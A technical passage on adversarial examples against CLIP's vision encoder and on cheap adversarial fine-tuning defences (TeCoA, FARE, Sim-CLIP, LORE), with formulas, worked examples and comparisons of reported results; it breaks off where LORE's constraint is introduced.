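# Cheap adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained vision and vision-language models

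## CLIP, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on images that an attack algorithm alters anew at each step. The algorithm changes pixel values in ways that a person hardly notices but that make a neural network give a wrong answer. The goal is for the model to answer correctly despite these changes. Much of the work concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021 to connect images with text. Assistants that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use CLIP's image-processing half, so a weakness in CLIP also affects them.

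### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs they collected from the internet.

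The training task is to work out which text belongs to which image. Each batch holds N pairs, and the training program computes the similarity of every image in the batch to every text, which gives a table of N × N numbers. The measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings after scaling each to length one. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image i to text j, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

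The first term is small when image i is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second is small when text i is closer to its own image than to the other images. The loss is called contrastive because it compares matching pairs with mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image is compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP learns τ along with the weights, and the training code caps 1/τ at 100.

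A model trained this way can sort images into categories that nobody labelled for it. The user writes one prompt per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds each prompt. CLIP then picks the category whose prompt lies closest to the image. With φ for the vision encoder, ψ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the prompt of class k, the probability of class k for an image x is

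$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_j))/\tau\right)}$$

Here is an example with three classes, invented similarities and 1/τ = 100:

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a car | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

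The similarities differ by only a few hundredths, but the scaling turns that into near certainty. Without it, the three probabilities would be 34%, 33% and 32%. Because the similarities are so close, a small movement of the image embedding is enough to change the answer. If the dog similarity drops to 0.23 and the cat similarity rises to 0.26, CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95%.

Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer. They apply "zero-shot" to any dataset not used in training, which is broader than the older sense of unseen object categories. Their best model correctly labelled 76.2% of test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Accuracy depends on how the prompts are worded. A bare class name can be ambiguous, since "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. The template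 "A photo of a {label}." improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

The text embeddings depend only on the class names, so the user computes them once and they stay fixed. An attacker who can alter only the image can therefore affect the prediction only through the vision encoder, and most defenses modify that encoder.

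### Adversarial examples under an ℓ∞ limit

Take an image x that the model classifies correctly as y. An adversarial example is a second image z that meets these conditions:

$$\arg\max_k \, p_k(z) \neq y, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon, \qquad z \text{ is a valid image}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a difference is the size of its largest entry, so the middle condition lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, but none by more than ε, the perturbation radius. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255 and models rescale them to between 0 and 1, which is why papers write ε as a fraction over 255. At ε = 2/255, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 118 and 122. Papers usually assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) does too.

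*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the number of pixels. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n even when the ℓ∞ limit stays fixed. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 2/255 the sum moves by about 1,180m. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The argument is exact for a linear model. For deep networks it is a hypothesis, which the paper supports by showing that an attack based on it works.

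That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. One step is accurate only if the loss is close to linear over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

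$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel value that has strayed outside the allowed range back to its edge. With ε = 2/255 and α = 1/255, three upward steps take the red value of 120 to 121, then 122, then 123, which the projection cuts back to 122. PGD usually begins at a random point within the radius, and PGD-k means PGD with k steps. (The name says descent although the attack climbs the loss; it is descent on the negative loss.)

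Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

PGD can still fail as a test of a defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give two causes. The first is the fixed step size, since a poor choice leaves the attack stuck at a mediocre loss. The second is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD cannot use it to improve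 the attack. A model can then look robust merely because its raw scores are large. Croce and Hein showed this on one published model. Dividing its scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made the same PGD attack far more successful.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step of 2ε, check their progress at set points, and halve the step when progress stalls, resuming from the best image found so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs for up to 5,000 trial images and no gradients, so hiding gradients gives little protection against it. Croce and Hein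 ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 points. They present it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked ones, which means little unless the attack and radius are given. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested an unmodified CLIP ViT-L/14 in *Robust CLIP*. Its vision encoder is a large transformer that reads an image in patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Averaged over 13 zero-shot datasets, the model's clean accuracy was 73.1%, and its robust accuracy was 0.0% under the two PGD variants from AutoAttack at ε = 2/255.

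CLIP's accuracy under attack was at most 0.1% on every dataset. On STL-10, a set of ten everyday categories, it fell from 99.3% to zero. PatchCamelyon has only two classes, tissue with and without tumour, so blind guessing would get about half of it right, but CLIP still fell from 52.0% to 0.0%. Schlarmann and colleagues ran only half of AutoAttack, but the other half could hardly have lowered these scores further.

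### Adversarial training and its cost

CLIP is not unusual in this. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, that scored 95.0% on clean images and 0.0% under PGD-20 at 8/255. The defence that has held up best for such classifiers is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues already practised a form of it in 2014, when they trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images of handwritten digits and cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its general statement as a min-max problem:

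$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimisation trains the model by adjusting the weights to lower that worst-case loss. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed images. Each step needs new perturbations because the earlier ones were computed for different weights.

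If the inner maximum were exact and the loss were small for every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the model. But PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so an adversarially trained model still needs testing with attacks stronger than those used in training. For the same reason, training against a weak attack can produce a model that resists that attack but few others.

Adversarial training improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. In the comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against PGD-7 reached 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with zero for an ordinary classifier. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, down from the ordinary classifier's 95.0%.

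Adversarial training with PGD is also slow. Every PGD step needs a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass to get the gradient for the pixels, which is about as much work as one weight update. Training with k attack steps therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. PGD-7 should then take about eight times as long, and the measured ratio was about seven, with 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 and 780 for ordinary training.

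Two methods make adversarial training faster for models trained from scratch. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues takes the pixel gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. This cut the CIFAR-10 run to 785 minutes with no loss of robustness. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to FGSM but started it from a random point within the radius. Each epoch (pass through the data) then takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. Their training reached 45% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in six minutes, although part of the speed gain came from general speed-ups that also cut PGD-7 training to 69 minutes. Single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to PGD. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues were still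 working to prevent this in *SORA* (2026).

Repeating CLIP's pretraining with attacked images is the obvious way to make it robust, but would take a great deal of compute. Radford and colleagues trained for 32 epochs on the 400 million pairs, and their largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 V100 GPUs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training usually takes five to ten times the compute of ordinary training, which would turn those 12 days into two to four months on the same machines. Even the fast method would roughly double the compute, and training could collapse partway through. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs, so anyone else would first have to assemble a comparable dataset.

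Wang and colleagues eventually pretrained a CLIP-style model adversarially, on a different web dataset. Most groups start from CLIP's released weights and train briefly on attacked images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) surveys recent work that takes this approach. Schlarmann and colleagues needed two epochs on ImageNet, which they estimate used about 0.2% of the compute of the original pretraining.

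## TeCoA: fine-tuning against class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), presented at ICLR 2023. When Schlarmann and colleagues set out to make CLIP's vision encoder robust, it was the only existing method they knew of. TeCoA applies the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The attack pushes an image's embedding away from the name of its class, and the training pulls it back.

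### One training step

TeCoA needs labelled images, and Mao and colleagues used ImageNet. Before training starts, the program puts each of the 1,000 class names into a prompt such as "This is a photo of a {}" and runs the prompts through CLIP's text encoder. The result is a table with one embedding per class. The text encoder stays frozen, so the table never changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, set out the rest of the procedure, which repeats for every batch:

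1. The vision encoder embeds the images, and the program computes the similarity of each image to each class embedding.
2. A softmax turns each image's similarities into class probabilities, and the program computes the cross-entropy from them.
3. PGD changes the pixels, within the radius ε, so as to raise the cross-entropy.
4. The program runs the attacked images through the vision encoder and updates the encoder's weights to lower the cross-entropy on them.

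In the notation of the previous section, the loss for an image x of class y is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_y))\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))\right)}$$

and the whole training problem is

$$\min_{\phi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z, y_i)$$

Schlarmann and colleagues print the loss in this form, without CLIP's temperature τ. As printed, the probability of the correct class could be at most 0.7% with 1,000 classes, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. The cosines therefore need to be divided by τ, as in CLIP's own classifier.

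In the dog example from the previous section, the attack cuts the probability of "dog" from 95% to 5%, which raises the loss from 0.05 to 3.05. Step 4 then adjusts the weights to move the same attacked image back toward "a photo of a dog".

This loss is close to the one CLIP was pretrained with, which is why the name includes "contrastive". The main difference is that TeCoA always uses the same 999 class names as an image's wrong answers, whereas pretraining uses the captions of the other images in the batch, which keep changing.

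### Class names instead of a new output layer

The usual way to fine-tune a vision model for classification is to put a new linear layer, or head, on top of it. The head has one weight vector $w_k$ per class, and the score of class k is the dot product of $w_k$ with the image embedding. One could train such a model adversarially without ever using the text encoder. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image embedding would be

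$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi(x)} = \sum_{k} \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\right) w_k$$

so each update moves the embedding towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from the others. A new head usually starts from random numbers. Its vectors have nothing to do with CLIP's text embeddings, and as the encoder adapts to them, nothing keeps a picture of a dog near the words "a photo of a dog". *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, describes the result as a collapse of the embedding space that images and texts share.

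A head also has a fixed number of outputs, so it can't score a class that was not in the training set. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) compared methods on new datasets and found that one method, PAFT, could not process the new classes because its linear layer is hard-coded.

TeCoA replaces the vectors $w_k$ with the frozen text embeddings. It keeps the "one-hot" labels of ordinary adversarial training, which mark only the correct class, although accounts of the method often treat those labels as the problem. The encoder then learns to resist attacks along directions that already have meaning in the text encoder's embedding space, and a user can still write a prompt for any class.

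Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, credit the structure of language for why TeCoA should help with classes that the training never included, but they don't go into detail. For example, CIFAR-10 has a "deer" category, while ImageNet has no deer but does have impalas and gazelles. Suppose, with invented weights, that the text embedding for "deer" is half the one for "impala", plus half the one for "gazelle", plus a remainder r. Then an image's similarity to "deer" is the average of its similarities to the two antelopes, plus a term that depends on r. If an attack can no longer shift the antelope similarities much, it can shift the deer similarity much only through r. This makes transfer plausible but does not guarantee it, because r may be large and the encoder must also resist attacks on photographs of deer, which it has not trained on.

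### The original experiment

Mao and colleagues trained at a radius of 1/255 for ten epochs, with two PGD steps per update. They tested the result on ImageNet and on 15 datasets not used in training. Average robustness across all 16 was more than 31 points higher than the original CLIP's. In their poster, Mao and Yang, two of the same authors, report a lower average gain of 24%, also over 16 datasets, and do not explain the difference.

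Schlarmann and colleagues later retested the released weights with the two stronger PGD variants from AutoAttack. They also trained a TeCoA model of their own at the same radius, with ten PGD steps instead of two, two epochs instead of ten, and a different optimiser. All the models are ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP that reads images in patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The robust columns are for attacks at 1/255:

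| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 62.2% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA, released weights | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% |

The original result holds up well here. A model trained only on ImageNet went from almost zero to 38.2% accuracy on datasets it had never seen, under a stronger attack than the one used in training. Its clean accuracy fell by about 14 points.

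In the last row, better training settings added 17.4 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet but none on the other datasets, so a better score on the training task doesn't necessarily mean better transfer. The settings also matter when reading later papers, because they don't all use the same TeCoA model as a baseline. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the revised settings, while *AGFT* (2026) follows the official ones.

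### Full fine-tuning and visual prompts

Mao and colleagues also compared two ways of adapting the model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the vision encoder. Visual prompt tuning keeps those weights fixed and learns a small addition to the input, such as a pattern of pixel values added to every image. Visual prompt tuning was more effective without text guidance, but full fine-tuning was more effective with it.

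A likely reason is that visual prompts leave the encoder unchanged, which limits how much they can damage the link between images and text, but also how much they can repair. Full fine-tuning can do more of both because it changes the encoder itself. Training against the text embeddings helps preserve the link, so the ability to change the encoder becomes an advantage.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the half of the comparison that has text guidance. They trained on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, and tested on that and 15 other datasets. Their visual prompts combined a learned pattern the size of the image with 100 learned tokens, which are extra input vectors for the transformer. The attack was PGD-10 at 1/255:

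| Model | Clean, average of 16 | Robust, average of 16 | Robust, TinyImageNet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 60.0% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuned on clean images | 54.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA, full fine-tuning | 47.0% | 27.0% | 19.3% |
| TeCoA, visual prompts | 28.5% | 18.3% | 18.6% |

On TinyImageNet, the visual prompts gave almost as much robustness as full fine-tuning, but almost none of it transferred. On the other 15 datasets, the prompted model averages 18.3% robust accuracy and the undefended CLIP 18.5%, so the prompts added no robustness there and halved CLIP's clean accuracy. In the clean fine-tuning row, which serves as a control, training with text targets but no attacked images made the model slightly less robust.

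Undefended CLIP still scores 17.4% under PGD-10, which suggests that PGD-10 is a weak test. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, it fell to 1.7%, and the fully fine-tuned TeCoA model fell from 27.0% to 10.3%. Full fine-tuning is still about nine points ahead of no defence. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) also found that prompt tuning gave only limited robustness.

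### Two faults in the loss

Schlarmann and colleagues argue that TeCoA's loss leaves too much of the embedding unprotected. They were promoting a rival method and would have benefited from a poorly trained TeCoA, but the version they retrained did far better on ImageNet than the released weights. Their objections are also to the loss itself, so they don't depend on the training settings.

One is that the loss contains only ImageNet's class names. Training can change an image's similarity to any other text without affecting the loss, so nothing corrects the change. In the deer example, this change is the remainder r. The problem is worst for categories finer than ImageNet's. ImageNet puts all sports cars in a single class, so an encoder can lose the features that separate one sports car from another without increasing the loss. Schlarmann and colleagues found that TeCoA-2, a ViT-L/14 fine-tuned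 at 2/255, gained 5.3 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet over the original CLIP but lost 27.8 points on Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell makes and models apart. They see no easy way round this as long as the targets are a fixed list of names. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, still make a similar criticism, that aligning images with fixed text embeddings reduces both clean accuracy and robustness.

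Their other objection concerns length. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a vector, so the training can stretch or shrink each image's embedding by any factor, and by a different factor for each image, without changing the loss. Take embeddings with just two numbers, and let the text embeddings be (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 0) for "cat". The last column stands for a later component that simply adds the two numbers:

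| Image embedding | Length | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "cat" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: (3, 4) | 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Stretched: (6, 8) | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 14 |
| Shrunk: (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The three embeddings are interchangeable for zero-shot classification, but not for an assistant such as LLaVA, which passes the encoder's output to a language model without first scaling it to length one. LLaVA's developers trained the connecting layer on outputs of the original size, and a changed encoder can produce values well outside that range. (The example is simplified, since LLaVA uses many vectors per image from the encoder's second-last layer, while TeCoA's loss applies to only one vector from the end.) Retraining the connecting layer could fix the mismatch, but it would have to be done separately for every assistant that uses the encoder.

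Schlarmann and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images to measure how far fine-tuning had moved the embeddings. On clean images, the average squared distance between the fine-tuned and original embeddings was 236.9 for TeCoA-2 and 292.7 for TeCoA-4. An attack at 4/255 moved the original CLIP's embeddings by 903.8 on the same measure. In unsquared distance, TeCoA's training moved the embeddings of clean images roughly half as far as an attack that breaks CLIP completely. Attacking TeCoA-2 at 4/255 only raised its figure from 236.9 to 301.9. Its embeddings are therefore stable under attack, but they differ from the original CLIP embeddings that other components were built to use.

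These distances combine changes of direction and length, so we can't tell from them how much each fault contributes. Schlarmann and colleagues propose FARE, which addresses both faults at once by using the original model's image embeddings as targets instead of the class names.

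## FARE: fine-tuning against the model's own embeddings

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) starts with two identical copies of CLIP's vision encoder. One copy stays frozen, while training changes the other until its embedding of an attacked image is close to the frozen copy's embedding of the clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues presented the method at ICML 2024.

### The loss

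Training repeats these steps for every batch:

1. The frozen encoder embeds the clean images. These embeddings are the targets.
2. PGD changes the pixels, within the radius ε, so as to push the trainable encoder's embedding of each image as far as possible from its target.
3. The program updates the trainable encoder's weights to shorten that distance.

With $\phi_{\text{org}}$ for the frozen encoder and $\phi$ for the trainable one, the loss for an image x is

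$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

(On the first batch the two encoders are still the same, so at the clean image the distance and its gradient are both zero. PGD has to start from a random point nearby or it would never move.)

This one term also restrains the encoder on clean images. The attacker is free to leave the image alone, so the worst-case distance is at least as large as the clean one:

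$$\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 \leq L_{\text{FARE}}(x)$$

If training could bring the loss to zero, the encoder would return CLIP's original embedding for the clean image and for every permitted attack on it. The new encoder could then replace the original in an assistant such as LLaVA, which would need no retraining.

The loss uses no labels or text, because each image's target comes from the image itself, so FARE could train on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet only to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. If an image's embedding doesn't change, neither does its similarity to any possible text, including the names of car models that ImageNet lumps together. The loss also penalises changes in an embedding's length, because it measures distance. Stretching an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8) adds 25 to FARE's loss but leaves TeCoA's unchanged.

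A drawback of FARE is that it also preserves CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP embeds a photograph of a wolf near "husky", FARE trains the new encoder to keep it there, while TeCoA would use the label to correct it. FARE does score lower than TeCoA on ImageNet itself.

A vision transformer keeps one vector, or token, for each patch of the image, plus a class token that gathers information from the whole image and becomes CLIP's embedding. FARE computes its loss on the class token alone, because Schlarmann and colleagues found that a loss over all the tokens took more memory and compute without improving the results. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo take all the tokens as input, so FARE protects most of their visual input only indirectly.

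### From distance to cosine similarity

FARE's loss measures distance, whereas CLIP classifies by cosine similarity. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. For a clean image with original embedding u and fine-tuned embedding v, and for any text embedding t,

$$|\cos(v, t) - \cos(u, t)| \leq \frac{2}{\max(\|u\|, \|v\|)} \, \|v - u\|$$

The proof starts by writing each cosine as an inner product of unit-length vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cosines of u and v with t then differ by at most the distance between $u/\|u\|$ and $v/\|v\|$. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most the sum of the distances from each point to $v/\|u\|$. The first distance is $\|v-u\|/\|u\|$. The second is $|\|v\| - \|u\||/\|u\|$, which is also at most $\|v-u\|/\|u\|$ by the reverse triangle inequality. The sum is therefore at most $2\|v-u\|/\|u\|$. Swapping u and v gives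 the same bound with $\|v\|$ in the denominator, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two.

We can check this with the two-number embeddings from the previous section. The original embedding is (3, 4), "dog" is (0, 1) and "cat" is (1, 0), so the original cosines are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat".

| Fine-tuned embedding | Shift | Bound on the change | Change for "dog" | Change for "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
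| (3.5, 4) | 0.50 | 0.19 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.57 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| (6, 8) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The bound holds in every row by a wide margin, but the prediction still changes from "dog" to "cat" in the second row, so limiting the change in cosine doesn't always preserve the prediction. To guarantee that a gap of 0.03 survives, like the one between "dog" and "cat" in the first section's example, each cosine must move by less than 0.015. The theorem guarantees this only if the embedding shifts by less than 0.75% of its length. The theorem explains why reducing the distance should help, but whether FARE keeps CLIP's accuracy has to be measured.

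The theorem also does not guarantee anything against attacks, because it compares two encoders on the same clean image. If we replace v with the fine-tuned embedding of an attacked image z, the right-hand side contains the distance that FARE tries to reduce. That would be a guarantee if anyone knew the largest value this distance can take, but PGD finds only a lower bound on that value.

### Measured drift and training settings

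Schlarmann and colleagues included FARE in the drift measurement described in the previous section, for which they attacked each image with 100 steps of the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. The table gives average squared distances from CLIP's original clean embedding, with attacks at 4/255:

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA-2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
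| FARE-2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE-4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

Taking square roots gives the distance that fine-tuning moved the clean embeddings, which is about 5.7 for FARE-2 and 15.4 for TeCoA-2. An attack moves the original CLIP's embeddings about 30 from their starting point, but FARE-4's only 9. Training at the larger radius makes the embeddings more stable under attack but somewhat less close to the original's on clean images.

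This comparison favours FARE almost by design, because it measures the quantity that FARE, unlike TeCoA, is trained to minimise. Better evidence comes from tasks that neither method was trained on, where FARE keeps more of CLIP's clean accuracy than TeCoA does and LLaVA produces better captions with FARE than with TeCoA.

Schlarmann and colleagues chose the training settings on the smaller ViT-B/32, trained at 4/255 with ten attack steps. The robust columns are again for attacks at 4/255:

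| Distance in the loss | Learning rate | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared ℓ2 | 0.00001 | 51.1% | 14.8% | 48.6% | 21.9% |
| Squared ℓ2 | 0.0001 | 51.7% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 23.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.00001 | 51.2% | 15.1% | 48.6% | 21.9% |

The higher learning rate helps most on ImageNet but lowers clean accuracy on other datasets by 4.2 points. FARE uses the lower rate because the aim was an encoder that works outside ImageNet. A tenfold change in weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made almost no difference.

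Replacing the squared ℓ2 distance between embeddings with the ℓ1 distance, which sums absolute differences instead of squared ones, changed no score by more than half a point. They kept squared ℓ2 because it is closely related to cosine similarity and they saw no reason to encourage drift concentrated in a few of the embedding's entries, as ℓ1 does.

### Sim-CLIP: comparing directions only

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) replace the ℓ2 distance with cosine similarity. They argue that distances between points become nearly uniform in high-dimensional spaces, so an ℓ2 loss can hardly distinguish an attacked copy of an image from an unrelated image. They add that ℓ2 favors similar pixels over similar meaning.

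Neither argument is convincing. FARE compares embeddings, not pixels. Hossain and Imteaj themselves note that the cosine loss is equivalent to a squared ℓ2 distance between unit vectors, and those vectors have just as many dimensions. The actual effect of switching to the cosine loss is to leave the embedding's length unconstrained again, which was one of TeCoA's faults.

Sim-CLIP is a "siamese" method, meaning that the clean image x and the attacked image x′ both pass through the same trainable encoder. With c for the clean embedding and p for the attacked one, the loss is

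$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\cos(p, \text{sg}(c)) + \cos(c, \text{sg}(p))\right]$$

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats a vector as a constant when computing gradients. The first term pulls the attacked embedding towards the clean one, and the second pulls the clean embedding towards the attacked one.

Sim-CLIP's loss contains no frozen encoder, which is a larger departure from FARE than the cosine. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would minimize this loss and be useless. Hossain and Imteaj use the stop-gradient to prevent such a collapse, but it can't do so in the loss as they print it. The first term supplies the gradient through p and the second the gradient through c. Both update the same weights, so their sum is half the gradient of −cos(p, c) without any stop-gradient. (Siamese methods that rely on a stop-gradient usually add a small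 network to one branch, which makes the two terms differ.) Sim-CLIP more likely avoids collapse because it starts from CLIP's own weights and trains for only two epochs on ImageNet, at the same low learning rate as FARE. The description of the attack is also puzzling because it includes a cross-entropy loss and the image's true label, although the training is supposed to discard labels.

Hossain and Imteaj still report better results for Sim-CLIP than for FARE. They put the encoders into LLaVA, had it caption everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. Under attack at 4/255, Sim-CLIP-4 scored 90.3 and FARE-4 scored 83.5. On clean images, they scored 122.3 and 119.4. Hossain and Imteaj also ran targeted attacks, which are meant to make LLaVA output a sentence the attacker chose. These succeeded in 1 of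 100 attempts on Sim-CLIP-2, 3 of 100 on FARE-2, and none on either model trained at 4/255.

In zero-shot classification, Sim-CLIP-4's reported lead over FARE-4 averages 3.4 points at 2/255 but only 0.4 points at 4/255. At 4/255, Sim-CLIP-4 averages 24.4% across the six datasets and FARE-4 averages 24.0%, and FARE-4 is ahead on two of them. The captioning attack was also mild. FARE-4 scored 83.5 under that attack, but 40.9 in the harsher test that Schlarmann and colleagues ran.

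The advantage is hard to detect under stronger attacks. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used a sequence of attacks modelled on that harsher test. On COCO, FARE-4 scored 35.1 and Sim-CLIP-4 scored 34.6 under attack at 4/255, compared with 117.3 and 106.8 on clean images. Averaged over three visual question-answering datasets, Sim-CLIP-4 answered 25.1% of questions correctly under attack and FARE-4 answered 22.0%.

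Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained both encoders on larger images (336 × 336 pixels) and then trained LLaVA around each. FARE-4 scored higher on average in captioning and question answering, with and without attacks. Under a single attack at 4/255, the caption scores were 55.0 for FARE-4 and 49.4 for Sim-CLIP-4. The two papers are hardly independent tests of Sim-CLIP-4, since they share a first author and report the same clean COCO score for it to two decimal places. Still, they give little reason to prefer Sim-CLIP to FARE.

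### LORE: a limit on clean drift

In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) keep FARE's loss and frozen encoder, but address a sharp drop in clean accuracy that they found early in FARE training. The drop is worse at larger radii. It happens because the encoder is not yet robust, so attacks move its embeddings far from their targets, and correcting them also shifts the clean embeddings. At radii of 8/255 or 10/255, much of what CLIP learned in pretraining may be lost permanently.

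An obvious repair is to add the clean distance to the loss with a fixed weight. Khodabandeh and colleagues tried a range of weights and found that each gain in robustness still cost a lot of clean accuracy. LORE (Lagrangian-Optimized Robust Embeddings) instead sets a limit on the clean drift of each image:

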